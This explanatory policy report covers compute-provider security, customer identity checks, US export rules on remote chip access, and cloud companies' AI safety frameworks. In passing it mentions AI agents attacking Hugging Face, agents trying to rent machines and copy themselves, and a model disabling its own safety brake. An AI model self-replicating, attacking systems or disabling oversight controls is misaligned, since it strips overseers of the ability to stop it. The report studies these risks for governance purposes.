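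SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, and all of them either confirmed a fix or let the testers verify one. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis also told that provider's customers and investors. This seems to have worked, and the same pressure from buyers improved ordinary cloud security. Only a handful of the providers automatically tracked newly published flaws, and most updated their software monthly or less often.

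We can learn much less about hyperscalers from these results. Nanos and colleagues don't name the providers with the worst failures, and they blame neoclouds in their headline. Microsoft's Azure passed all four checks in a comparison where an unnamed low-rated provider failed all four, but it was running an outdated Nvidia driver in both environments where the testers checked the driver. An outdated driver may give an attacker an opening, but it doesn't show that one customer can read another's data. The testers also didn't examine whether a cloud provider's own executives could steal a model.

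Frontier developers avoid many of these failures because they rent whole servers and usually give the provider only read access to their systems. Firmware remains a risk because a developer may receive a server that someone else has used. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent chips from neoclouds, so a developer that signs with a hyperscaler should still ask whose data centre will hold its weights.

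### An attempt to make security binding

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to make some of these precautions a legal condition of getting chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and attached security conditions to approvals for large data centres abroad. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The rule used the government's leverage at a good moment, because an operator that wants chips has a strong reason to fix its locks and firmware before the chips arrive. A careless neocloud would have had to meet the conditions even if its customers never asked for them. But regulators need requirements that an inspector can check, and RAND's levels weren't written for this. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An export rule also affects data centres abroad more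 than those in the United States, such as Anthropic's Indiana campus.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most companies had to comply, so nobody found out whether the conditions would have worked. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic covered who could use Fable and Mythos, and left Anthropic and its providers to secure the data centres holding the models' weights.

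## Identity checks on customers who rent AI computing power

A cloud company can't refuse a dangerous customer without knowing who the customer is. Amazon knows who Anthropic is, but a newly registered company that wants 2,000 chips could be run by almost anyone. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to identify such customers. Researchers and companies have proposed them for AI since 2023, and in November 2026 the American government legally required some of them for data centres abroad.

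### What banks do, and how it might carry over

Banks have used know-your-customer (KYC) checks for decades to catch money launderers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for applying similar checks to customers who rent AI computing power.

| Step | At a bank | At a compute provider, as Egan and Heim propose |
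|---|---|---|
| Identity | Check the customer's name and papers against official records | Check the company's proof of incorporation, tax number, registered office and directors |
| Beneficial owner | Find out which people ultimately own or control the customer | The same, with each owner's nationality, date of birth, home address and identity number |
| Risk rating | Examine riskier customers more closely | Ask what the chips are for, and compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles from the government |
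| Continuing review | Watch for unusual transactions | Watch for sudden growth, or for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
| Reporting | Tell the Treasury about suspicious activity | Tell the government about customers who match a high-risk profile |

Under the Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer has an indirect stake of 30%, so the provider should learn that person's name even if it isn't on the contract.

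A case from Norway shows why a customer's owner matters. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the chips were in a data centre run by Nscale, a British neocloud. Nscale's customer was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. But when Nscale filed papers for an American stock market listing, it didn't mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Nscale presumably knew who owned Spring, but a regulator who read only the filing would have seen a company in Singapore.

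### The proposals of 2023

Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers who use about as much computing power as it takes to train a leading model. In 2023 they suggested starting with the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2 and reviewing the threshold regularly. The provider would use billing data to add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

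Egan and Heim don't expect customers above the threshold to surprise providers often. A customer who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who already want to know whether the customer can pay. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would cross it by accident.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself lead to a report. The provider would keep records of everyone above it, and report only those who matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include:

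- a place on an American sanctions list or export blacklist
- owners, directors, internet addresses or large flows of data with links to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for much more computing power than the leading models of the day need

Most of these warning signs concern foreign rivals and criminals. A request for an unusual amount of computing power is the most relevant to AI safety, because a provider should call any unknown company that wants to train a model ten times larger than anyone else's, wherever its directors come from.

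The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end a customer's service. Egan and Heim also want rewards for whistleblowers and heavy fines, partly because of what happened with banks. American regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, banks began to report much more, and their customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

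Microsoft had called for KYC checks a few months earlier, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Its version, KY3C, stood for knowing the cloud, the customers and the content. The developer of a powerful model would know which cloud the model ran on, the company dealing with customers would know who they were, and labels would help the public recognise AI-generated content. These were principles more than a working scheme, with no numerical threshold and no list of cases to report. But a large cloud company was publicly supporting a duty to check customers, which Egan and Heim counted as goodwill that a regulator could use.

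### Bills and draft rules, 2021–2026

The US government first took an interest in identifying cloud customers because hackers often rent American servers for their attacks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record the identities of their foreign customers. The department published a draft rule in January 2024. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had expanded the department's task to cover AI.

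The draft would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The draft set no minimum purchase size for identity checks, so even a student in Chile renting a $10 server would have had to go through them. Providers would also have had to question their American customers, at least enough to confirm that they were American. Egan and Heim had instead suggested light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest users of AI chips.

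The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In December 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was still asking for a legal duty to screen customers.

California came closer. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, passed the state legislature in August 2024. It included duties for anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

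1. find out who the customer was and what its business purpose was
2. assess whether it intended to train such a model
3. keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
4. be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

These duties would have applied equally to Californian and Chinese customers, because the bill targeted dangerous models rather than foreign rivals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, a narrower law he signed a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

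Congress has concentrated on China. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of American chips as it controls their export. The act would give the department firmer legal ground to require cloud companies to check their customers, though it would not itself require those checks. The bill was still before Congress in June, when the department made legally doubtful use of its existing powers against Claude Fable 5.

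That same month, Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced a bill that would require KYC rules for American cloud companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), the rules are meant to determine whether certain foreign entities are using data centres in the United States to train AI models. Moolenaar said that the bill would require cloud platforms to verify their users' identity. Gottheimer said that it would give companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing and report" bad actors, which sounds more like permission than a requirement. The bill could do both if it makes the checks compulsory and protects companies that choose to report what they find. That protection may matter a good deal, because a company that reports a customer on a suspicion risks a lawsuit for breaking its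 privacy promises.

The Commerce Department wrote one firm KYC requirement before November 2026, and it applied to buyers in China rather than to American data centres. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the treatment of some chip exports to China and Macau. The bureau, which handles export controls for the department, had presumed that it would refuse such licences and now considers them case by case. Among other conditions, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

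### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could go abroad to rent computing power from advanced American chips that they couldn't freely buy. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that sellers already needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, traces the different treatment of renting to a 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over a network is not subject to export rules.

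One hint of a change had come in January 2025, when the US Department of Commerce added a "red flag" for cloud providers that train advanced AI models, according to *US Department of Commerce establishes export control framework* (2025). In export law, a red flag is a warning sign that a company must look into before going ahead.

The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gets around the 2009 opinion by controlling the chips instead of the rental. If a data centre in Norway orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, a seller that knows about the plan now needs a licence to ship the chips. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so the seller can't protect itself by not asking.

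If the data centre buys the chips for Norwegian customers and signs up the Chinese developer a year later, the rule treats this as a new transfer of the chips. The data centre then needs a licence.

The same restrictions apply to customers from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, which include Russia and Iran. They also apply to subsidiaries anywhere else if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

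| Situation | Who needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Chips are going to a data centre abroad that will give Chinese companies significant computing power | Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, if it knows this |
| A data centre abroad starts serving such customers later | The data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer |
| A data centre abroad was already serving them before November 19, 2026 | The data centre, by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue |
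| Chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, whoever the users will be, unless the receiving company or its ultimate parent is American and the exporter files reports |

The bureau chose the five countries in the last row because it thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with someone else. It will decide applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. A data centre that needed a licence by February and didn't get one would "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that depends on buying new Nvidia chips. The bureau also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

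### How much computing power is "significant"

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

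989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its TPP is the same for both. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them would reach the threshold. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the threshold.

This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier AI. A developer with 760 H100s would need about 14 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required reports. The rule therefore covers developers far smaller than those Egan and Heim had in mind, as well as companies that only want to run models. It still leaves out universities and most small companies, because renting 760 H100s would cost around $37 million a year at $5.60 an hour per chip, the price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024.

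The threshold measures capacity, not use over time. A Chinese customer who rents 5,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one who rents 700 for five years doesn't, even though the second does far more computation. Capacity is easier to check in advance because the data centre's operator knows how many chips it is renting out.

The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether this applies to them, and whether to keep the machines that serve Chinese customers separate. The rule also counts a controlled chip inside a foreign server even if the chip makes up little of the server's value, although export rules often ignore such small amounts of American content.

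The bureau issued all this as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately but may still change. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up data centres to be among the main subjects of those comments.

### What the rule leaves out

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor, need no licence under the remote access control. The bureau reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok is famous for recommending videos. But ByteDance also develops large AI models, and it could use the same chips for both.

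A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is running, which providers find hard to see. It could ask the customer and check whether the chips' power use fits the answer, but an exemption worth hundreds of millions of dollars would give the customer a good reason to disguise its work.

Data centres in the United States are another gap. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which happens when a chip stays in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents that chip seems to fall outside the new control, whether the company is in Ohio or Beijing. The Moolenaar–Gottheimer bill addresses data centres in the United States, which hold far more of the hyperscalers' chips than those abroad.

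It is also unclear whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" on this question. The bureau may consider an arrangement illegal even if the neocloud thought it was using a well-known loophole.

The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights. The government now focuses more on who rents the chips abroad than on the risk of someone stealing the models on them.

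### Keeping chips from rivals is not the same as making AI safe

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.) The rule lists the dangers: better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

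Some of these are also safety concerns, but the rule sorts customers by where their parent company is headquartered, with almost no regard for how they behave. Under this control, a Chinese developer with excellent testing would need a licence to rent 800 chips, while a British developer could rent 50,000 chips in Norway and train a model with no safety testing without needing a licence.

Export controls and AI safety oversight can use the same identity checks. A data centre operator that can trace a customer's ownership through three holding companies can do so for any reason, and a regulator with a list of large customers can ask them about safety as easily as about China. Egan and Heim hoped for this. They presented their scheme as a way to close a gap in export controls, and said it could later be used to check whether a customer followed safe development practices.

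They can also conflict. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against banning Chinese companies from American clouds. The US government cannot take back an exported chip or see what it is used for, whereas a provider can meter a rented chip and switch it off. Under a ban, American companies would lose business, and Chinese developers would be pushed towards their own chips or other suppliers. Egan and Heim preferred to restrict only organisations on the export blacklist and monitor the rest. The November rule is stricter, although it requires licences rather than imposing a ban. If the bureau refuses most applications, the United States will slow some Chinese developers down but know less about what all of them are doing. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how far ahead a few thousand chips can put a developer, and on whether anyone would have used the information.

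Cloud companies would learn little from even a perfect identity check on the best-known developers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, whose identity every cloud company already knew.

### Microsoft's plan of December 2026

Microsoft returned to the subject on December 8, 2026, with a much broader set of proposals. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that safety can't depend on developers alone, because cloud companies, app makers and others each see different risks and control different safeguards. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, reports that Microsoft wants federal lawmakers to require cloud providers to know their customers, among other steps. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the campaign looks more like an attempt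 to hold back smaller rivals.

Microsoft wants customers checked at several points in the supply chain. The checks would apply to customers who rent computing power on the scale of frontier AI or get special access to a model's riskier abilities. The provider would find out who the customer is and who ultimately controls it. It would then keep watching for signs that the customer was evading the rules or misusing the service, or that someone had broken into the customer's account.

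Suppose a security firm rents chips from a cloud company, installs an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws, and sells the results to banks. The cloud company would check the security firm's identity, and the firm would check anyone who wanted to use the model directly. If the firm instead bought access to a developer's restricted model, the developer or the cloud company selling it would do the checking. Continued monitoring after these checks is also important, as the Storm-2139 case showed.

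Identity checks on customers who rent chips could be especially useful for open-weight models, which people can use without going through the developer. The News International, citing Reuters, reports that Smith sees KYC as an extra layer of protection for these models. It also notes that they benefit cloud companies by creating demand for computing power from many more customers. A check would still miss someone who ran a small model on a few chips.

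Microsoft wants governments to agree on a common baseline, including shared triggers for closer examination. If Norway, Singapore and the United States all required a full ownership check for orders of a certain size, a customer could not avoid the check by choosing one country over another. The baseline would also cover continued monitoring, record keeping and legally protected ways to share information. Banks have had such a baseline for decades through the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly names countries with poor safeguards. Egan and Heim proposed a similar body for computing power.

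The plan treats AI agents partly as customers to identify. Each agent would have its own identity, a person or company answerable for it, a defined purpose, and only the permissions it needs for its task. Egan and Heim had raised the same worry in a footnote about a model that spreads like a computer worm and rents computing power to copy itself. A provider that required its customers to be real legal entities would make this harder. In its 2025 RepliBench tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents could rent cloud machines but struggled to get past identity checks, though agents have become far more capable since.

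For the most consequential systems, Microsoft also proposes an "externally controlled" and "tested" safety brake that can pause, isolate or end unauthorised activity. External control is important because a model that can change its own settings might disable a brake inside its own software, and testing is important because an untried brake may not work. According to *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026), Smith had called in October for an emergency brake and incident reports.

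A cloud company is an obvious candidate to be able to shut down an AI system, since it controls the power and the network. SB 1047 would have required something close to this of cluster operators. But on rented servers, the provider's shutdown would switch off everything the customer runs. The developer would need a more selective way to stop the system, with the provider's shutdown as a backup if that failed.

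The rest of the plan is aimed mainly at governments. They would test the most advanced models before release, and this testing would be legally required instead of voluntary as it is today. They would limit AI that conducts AI research by itself, tightening the limits as the systems became more capable and independent. They would also take legal authority in advance to restrict a developer's access to resources such as computing power if milder measures weren't enough. That authority would depend on the identity checks, because a government can't restrict a developer's computing power without knowing which clouds supply it and under what names.

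Microsoft also wants governments and industry to act before a dangerous ability spreads, by repairing software, improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and preparing for accidents. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents and get legal protection for sharing information about near misses.

### Cost and privacy

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime, including $40.7 billion in the United States. But a bank has millions of customers to check, while a cloud company has few who rent AI chips by the thousand. If a customer pays $37 million a year, a few days of a lawyer's work to find out who owns the customer adds very little to the bill, and salespeople will already have asked some of the same questions.

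The cost argument against identity checks is much stronger for model services, where a customer can start with a few dollars. AWS has been making it easier to start using models on Bedrock, and thorough checks on everyone would undo that. Microsoft's plan avoids most of this problem by checking only customers who want large amounts of computing power or special access.

The government would need money too. The Treasury bureau that enforces the bank rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024. A similar unit for AI could be much smaller, but it would need people who understand both corporate ownership and AI clusters. Cloud companies can pay them more. Egan and Heim worry that a regulator with too little expertise of its own would come to depend on the companies it supervises.

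Egan and Heim's scheme limits the intrusion on customers' privacy. The provider would rely on ownership papers and bills, and wouldn't open the customer's files or code. Egan and Heim expect industry to react strongly to more intrusive checks, and point to the 2016 dispute over Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. These limits make it hard for the provider to confirm what the customer says the chips are for.

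The checks would still create new files of home addresses and identity numbers that thieves would want to steal. This seems a reasonable burden for the directors of a company that rents a thousand chips, and their bank already has the same details. The burden is greater for an independent security researcher who has to show a passport to get special access to a model's hacking abilities.

### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

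Shell companies do little or no business and exist mainly to hold assets or hide who owns them. Egan and Heim expected them to become less of a problem because, from January 2024, companies registered in the United States would have to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from this requirement. Providers can still ask customers who owns them, but have lost an official source for checking the answer.

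A small government team could look closely at a few hundred companies that rent AI chips in bulk, though nobody could investigate every company that opens a bank account. Egan and Heim suggest spot checks of this kind. A company with no visible business would also find it hard to spend $37 million a year on chips without raising suspicion. But a determined government could invent a convincing company, and would have the money and experience to do it.

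Resellers stand between the provider and the people using its chips. A neocloud whose chips Microsoft rents out again may know only that its customer is Microsoft. The November rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so the neocloud needs to learn something about Microsoft's customers or trust Microsoft to check them. Microsoft can probably do this well, but a small reseller may have fewer staff, less to lose and a strong wish to keep its one big client. Egan and Heim would have providers look into anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips, and a contract could forbid subletting without permission.

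A customer could also spread its orders over several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centres, under the same name, without any of the centres needing a licence for the rental. This arrangement would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but well enough for running finished models or many small experiments.

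To catch this, the providers would have to compare customers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. It finds only matching entries, so a customer who used a different shell company at each provider would go undetected unless the providers compared beneficial owners instead of company names. American competition authorities have said that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to break antitrust law, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance on comparing customers.

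Providers could avoid sharing with competitors by sending their lists to the government, which would add up the totals. But under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would report only high-risk customers, so a customer who deliberately stayed below every threshold wouldn't be on any list. The government would need a second, lower threshold at which providers reported only the owner's name and the number of chips.

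## AI security standards written by cloud companies

Since 2023, cloud companies have written security guidance for AI, both alone and through industry groups. Most of it explains how to protect an AI system from attackers, and any company can use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each also published a plan for what to do if one of their own models becomes dangerous.

### Google's framework and the Coalition for Secure AI

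Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. Its six elements are mostly about extending the security that companies already have. For example, a company that checks what people type into its website for malicious commands should check prompts as well, since an attacker can hide instructions in a document that a model reads.

Google wrote the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on its own, and companies that use it check their own compliance. Google's online questionnaire gives a company a list of its likely weaknesses, but no certificate. A company faces no penalty for ignoring SAIF unless a contract with a customer requires it to comply.

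In July 2024, Google helped found the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which is part of the non-profit standards body OASIS Open. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were also founding members. Members' employees write most of its guidance, on subjects such as signing model files so that users can detect tampering. CoSAI doesn't inspect companies to check whether they follow the guidance.

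Some of the coalition's work resembles Google's. In 2025 Google proposed that every AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions by itself, should have a human controller, limited powers and actions that people can observe. The coalition's principles for agents, published that summer, set out much the same requirements. Google also gave the coalition SAIF's catalogue of risks and controls. The resemblance doesn't prove that Google persuaded its rivals, because security engineers have long restricted what programs can do and logged what they did.

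CoSAI leaves out much of AI safety. Its charter covers threats such as stolen models and poisoned training data, but excludes harmful content, including malware that a model writes for a user. A cloud company could follow all of the coalition's guidance and still sell a model that is very helpful to criminals.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry group behind the Cloud Controls Matrix, published an AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 controls in 18 areas and divides responsibility for them among the cloud provider, the model's developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the customer. If a bank's chatbot leaks account details, the bank can use the matrix to help work out who was responsible for preventing the leak.

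Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the alliance's AI safety work when it began in 2023, but specialists from many other organisations helped write the matrix.

The alliance's assurance scheme, STAR for AI, has two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the matrix and posts its answers in a public register. Level 2 also requires an outside auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The auditor checks whether the company has a working process for finding and reducing the risks of its AI systems, but does not necessarily test all 243 controls in the matrix. A company that fails can lose its certificate, and may then lose some customers that require one.

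### Plans for dangerous models

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards the models need. Microsoft says its framework grew out of promises that it and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024, with the support of several governments. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a plan, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind.

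Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It does this several times during development, and then at least every six months.
2. If a model performs at the frontier, specialists test it for particular dangers. They give it tools and extra training to find out the most it can do.
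3. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger.
4. A model rated high or critical gets more safeguards, and the specialists rate it again.
5. Executives decide whether to release it. They can approve only models that now rate low or medium.

For biological weapons, a model rates medium if it gives some help to someone with a PhD in a related field who is developing a known threat. It rates high if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with an ordinary science education, though honest testers could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful.

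Amazon published its framework in February 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Both frameworks differ from Microsoft's mainly in the dangers they cover.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with defined thresholds | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
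| Who decides on release | Senior leadership | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Google's own governance bodies |
| Role of outsiders | Testing by specialist firms and academics | Testing, when Microsoft's internal experts decide to involve them | Advice and evaluations, where Google thinks them appropriate |
| If safeguards aren't good enough | No public release | Development and release pause | Google does not accept the risk |

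Microsoft also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it is still working out how to set thresholds for them. It added both after the European Union finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it matched the framework's scope to laws in the EU, California and New York. So in this case governments influenced Microsoft's standard at least as much as Microsoft influenced them.

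None of the three companies lets an outsider overrule its decision to release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that frameworks from Google DeepMind and four other developers had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked genuinely independent audits. A critique titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new version's stronger security standard but called its governance section thin.

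Google's framework recommends a level of protection for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Unusually, it also lets Google accept a lower level if that matches or exceeds the protection other developers give similar models. Google argues that some precautions do society little good unless the whole industry takes them. This is true when a thief could get the same dangerous ability from any of several companies. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak security to justify its own.

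Companies that broke one of these frameworks used to face little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The publicity would probably still hurt Google more than the fine, because Google Cloud takes in $1 million about every five minutes.

### Do the frameworks cover other developers' models?

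Cloud companies' safety frameworks mostly don't apply to the models they host for other developers. Amazon's framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Microsoft's "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", where "first party" means Microsoft's own. Google's almost certainly covers only Gemini, because it discusses risks from "our models" and ties its tests to the process of developing them. Its scope clause is less clear. It covers "severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" without specifying whose models, which could include Claude on Google's platform.

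Microsoft makes one exception, for another developer's model that it changes substantially. The exception applies only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which would take 1,000 H100s nearly four months at the 34% utilisation assumed earlier.

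DeepSeek-R1 shows how high this bar is. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model that R1 is based on. Microsoft altered R1 before hosting it, and those changes would have had to take more than 900,000 chip-hours to bring R1 under the framework. Retraining a model to behave better normally takes a tiny fraction of that.

This gap is less serious for Claude or GPT because Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks, which apply wherever customers buy the models, and three cloud companies repeating the same tests would be wasteful. But a second check can be useful. Amazon's researchers found the problem with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although Amazon's framework did not require them to look.

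The gap is more serious for models whose developers have no such plan. METR's list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or MiniMax at the end of 2025, when Amazon was already offering models from all four on Bedrock. If one of these models could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, Amazon's framework wouldn't require the company to find out, or to stop selling the model if it did.

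Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, another internal rulebook, may fill part of this gap. Microsoft announced a rewritten version in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), covering the models, platforms and applications it develops and deploys. According to Lagonsin's *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (2026), the requirements now depend partly on whether Microsoft built a system or is only deploying it. A hosted model could therefore have to meet some of them, but Microsoft checks its own compliance.

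Physical security is different, because a cloud company protects its buildings the same way no matter who owns the models inside. Amazon writes that the people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software on the machines, and that it keeps records of physical access for at least ten years. Amazon lists these measures to explain how it protects its own models, but they should also protect Claude's weights in the same buildings.

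### From a company's promise to an audit

All three companies have some version of a simple requirement that very few people should be able to access a model's weights. This is much easier to audit than a judgement about biological weapons.

Microsoft promises that if a model rates high for any danger, it will restrict access to the model's weights mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Amazon's engineers must belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware security token to access any model data. Amazon says it audits these groups regularly and updates them automatically when people change jobs.

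The AI Controls Matrix and the older cloud matrix share a more general version, under which a company should give each person the least access the job requires and review that access from time to time. This principle, known as least privilege, is also in SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of controls on which FedRAMP is based. Microsoft names SP 800-53 and SOC 2 among the standards it draws on for model security. The 2025 AI security requirements from ETSI, a European standards body, come closer to the original promise. They mention model weights by name and call for developers to protect confidential ones in proportion to the risk.

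An auditor can then test whether the company follows its rule. Suppose 400 employees have access to a model's weights, and 5 of them should have lost it when they changed jobs. An auditor who checks 25 names at random has about a 28% chance of picking at least one of the five. Checking all 400 against personnel records would find all five. Software can do this every day, and Amazon claims its own does.

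The general rule therefore passes from company to public standard to audit, but its specific application to dangerous AI does not. NIST lets the company decide who needs access, so an auditor could approve a list of 400 people when 40 would have been enough. Habryka's dispute with Anthropic was partly about how many people such a list could include.

An audit can also miss a wrong rating. Microsoft's limit on access applies only to models it has rated high or critical. Its internal auditors can review how the framework works, but a SOC 2 auditor wouldn't normally check whether a model rated medium should have been rated high. If Microsoft rates a model too low, it can pass the audit without ever applying the limit.

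A certificate may also cover the wrong product. Microsoft keeps a public catalogue of products that have ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certification. A developer that wants to store weights on Azure should check that the certificate covers the machines it will rent, not just Microsoft's office software.

In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of its security controls written specifically for AI systems, which could strengthen audits. For instance, a requirement to justify each person's access to model weights would give auditors something more concrete to check, though it wouldn't show them which models are dangerous.

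### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Google was the only one of the three largest cloud companies to sign the accord, though SpaceX also rents out AI chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon went to the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Cloud companies don't seem to have led the drafting either. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the draft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it.

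The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

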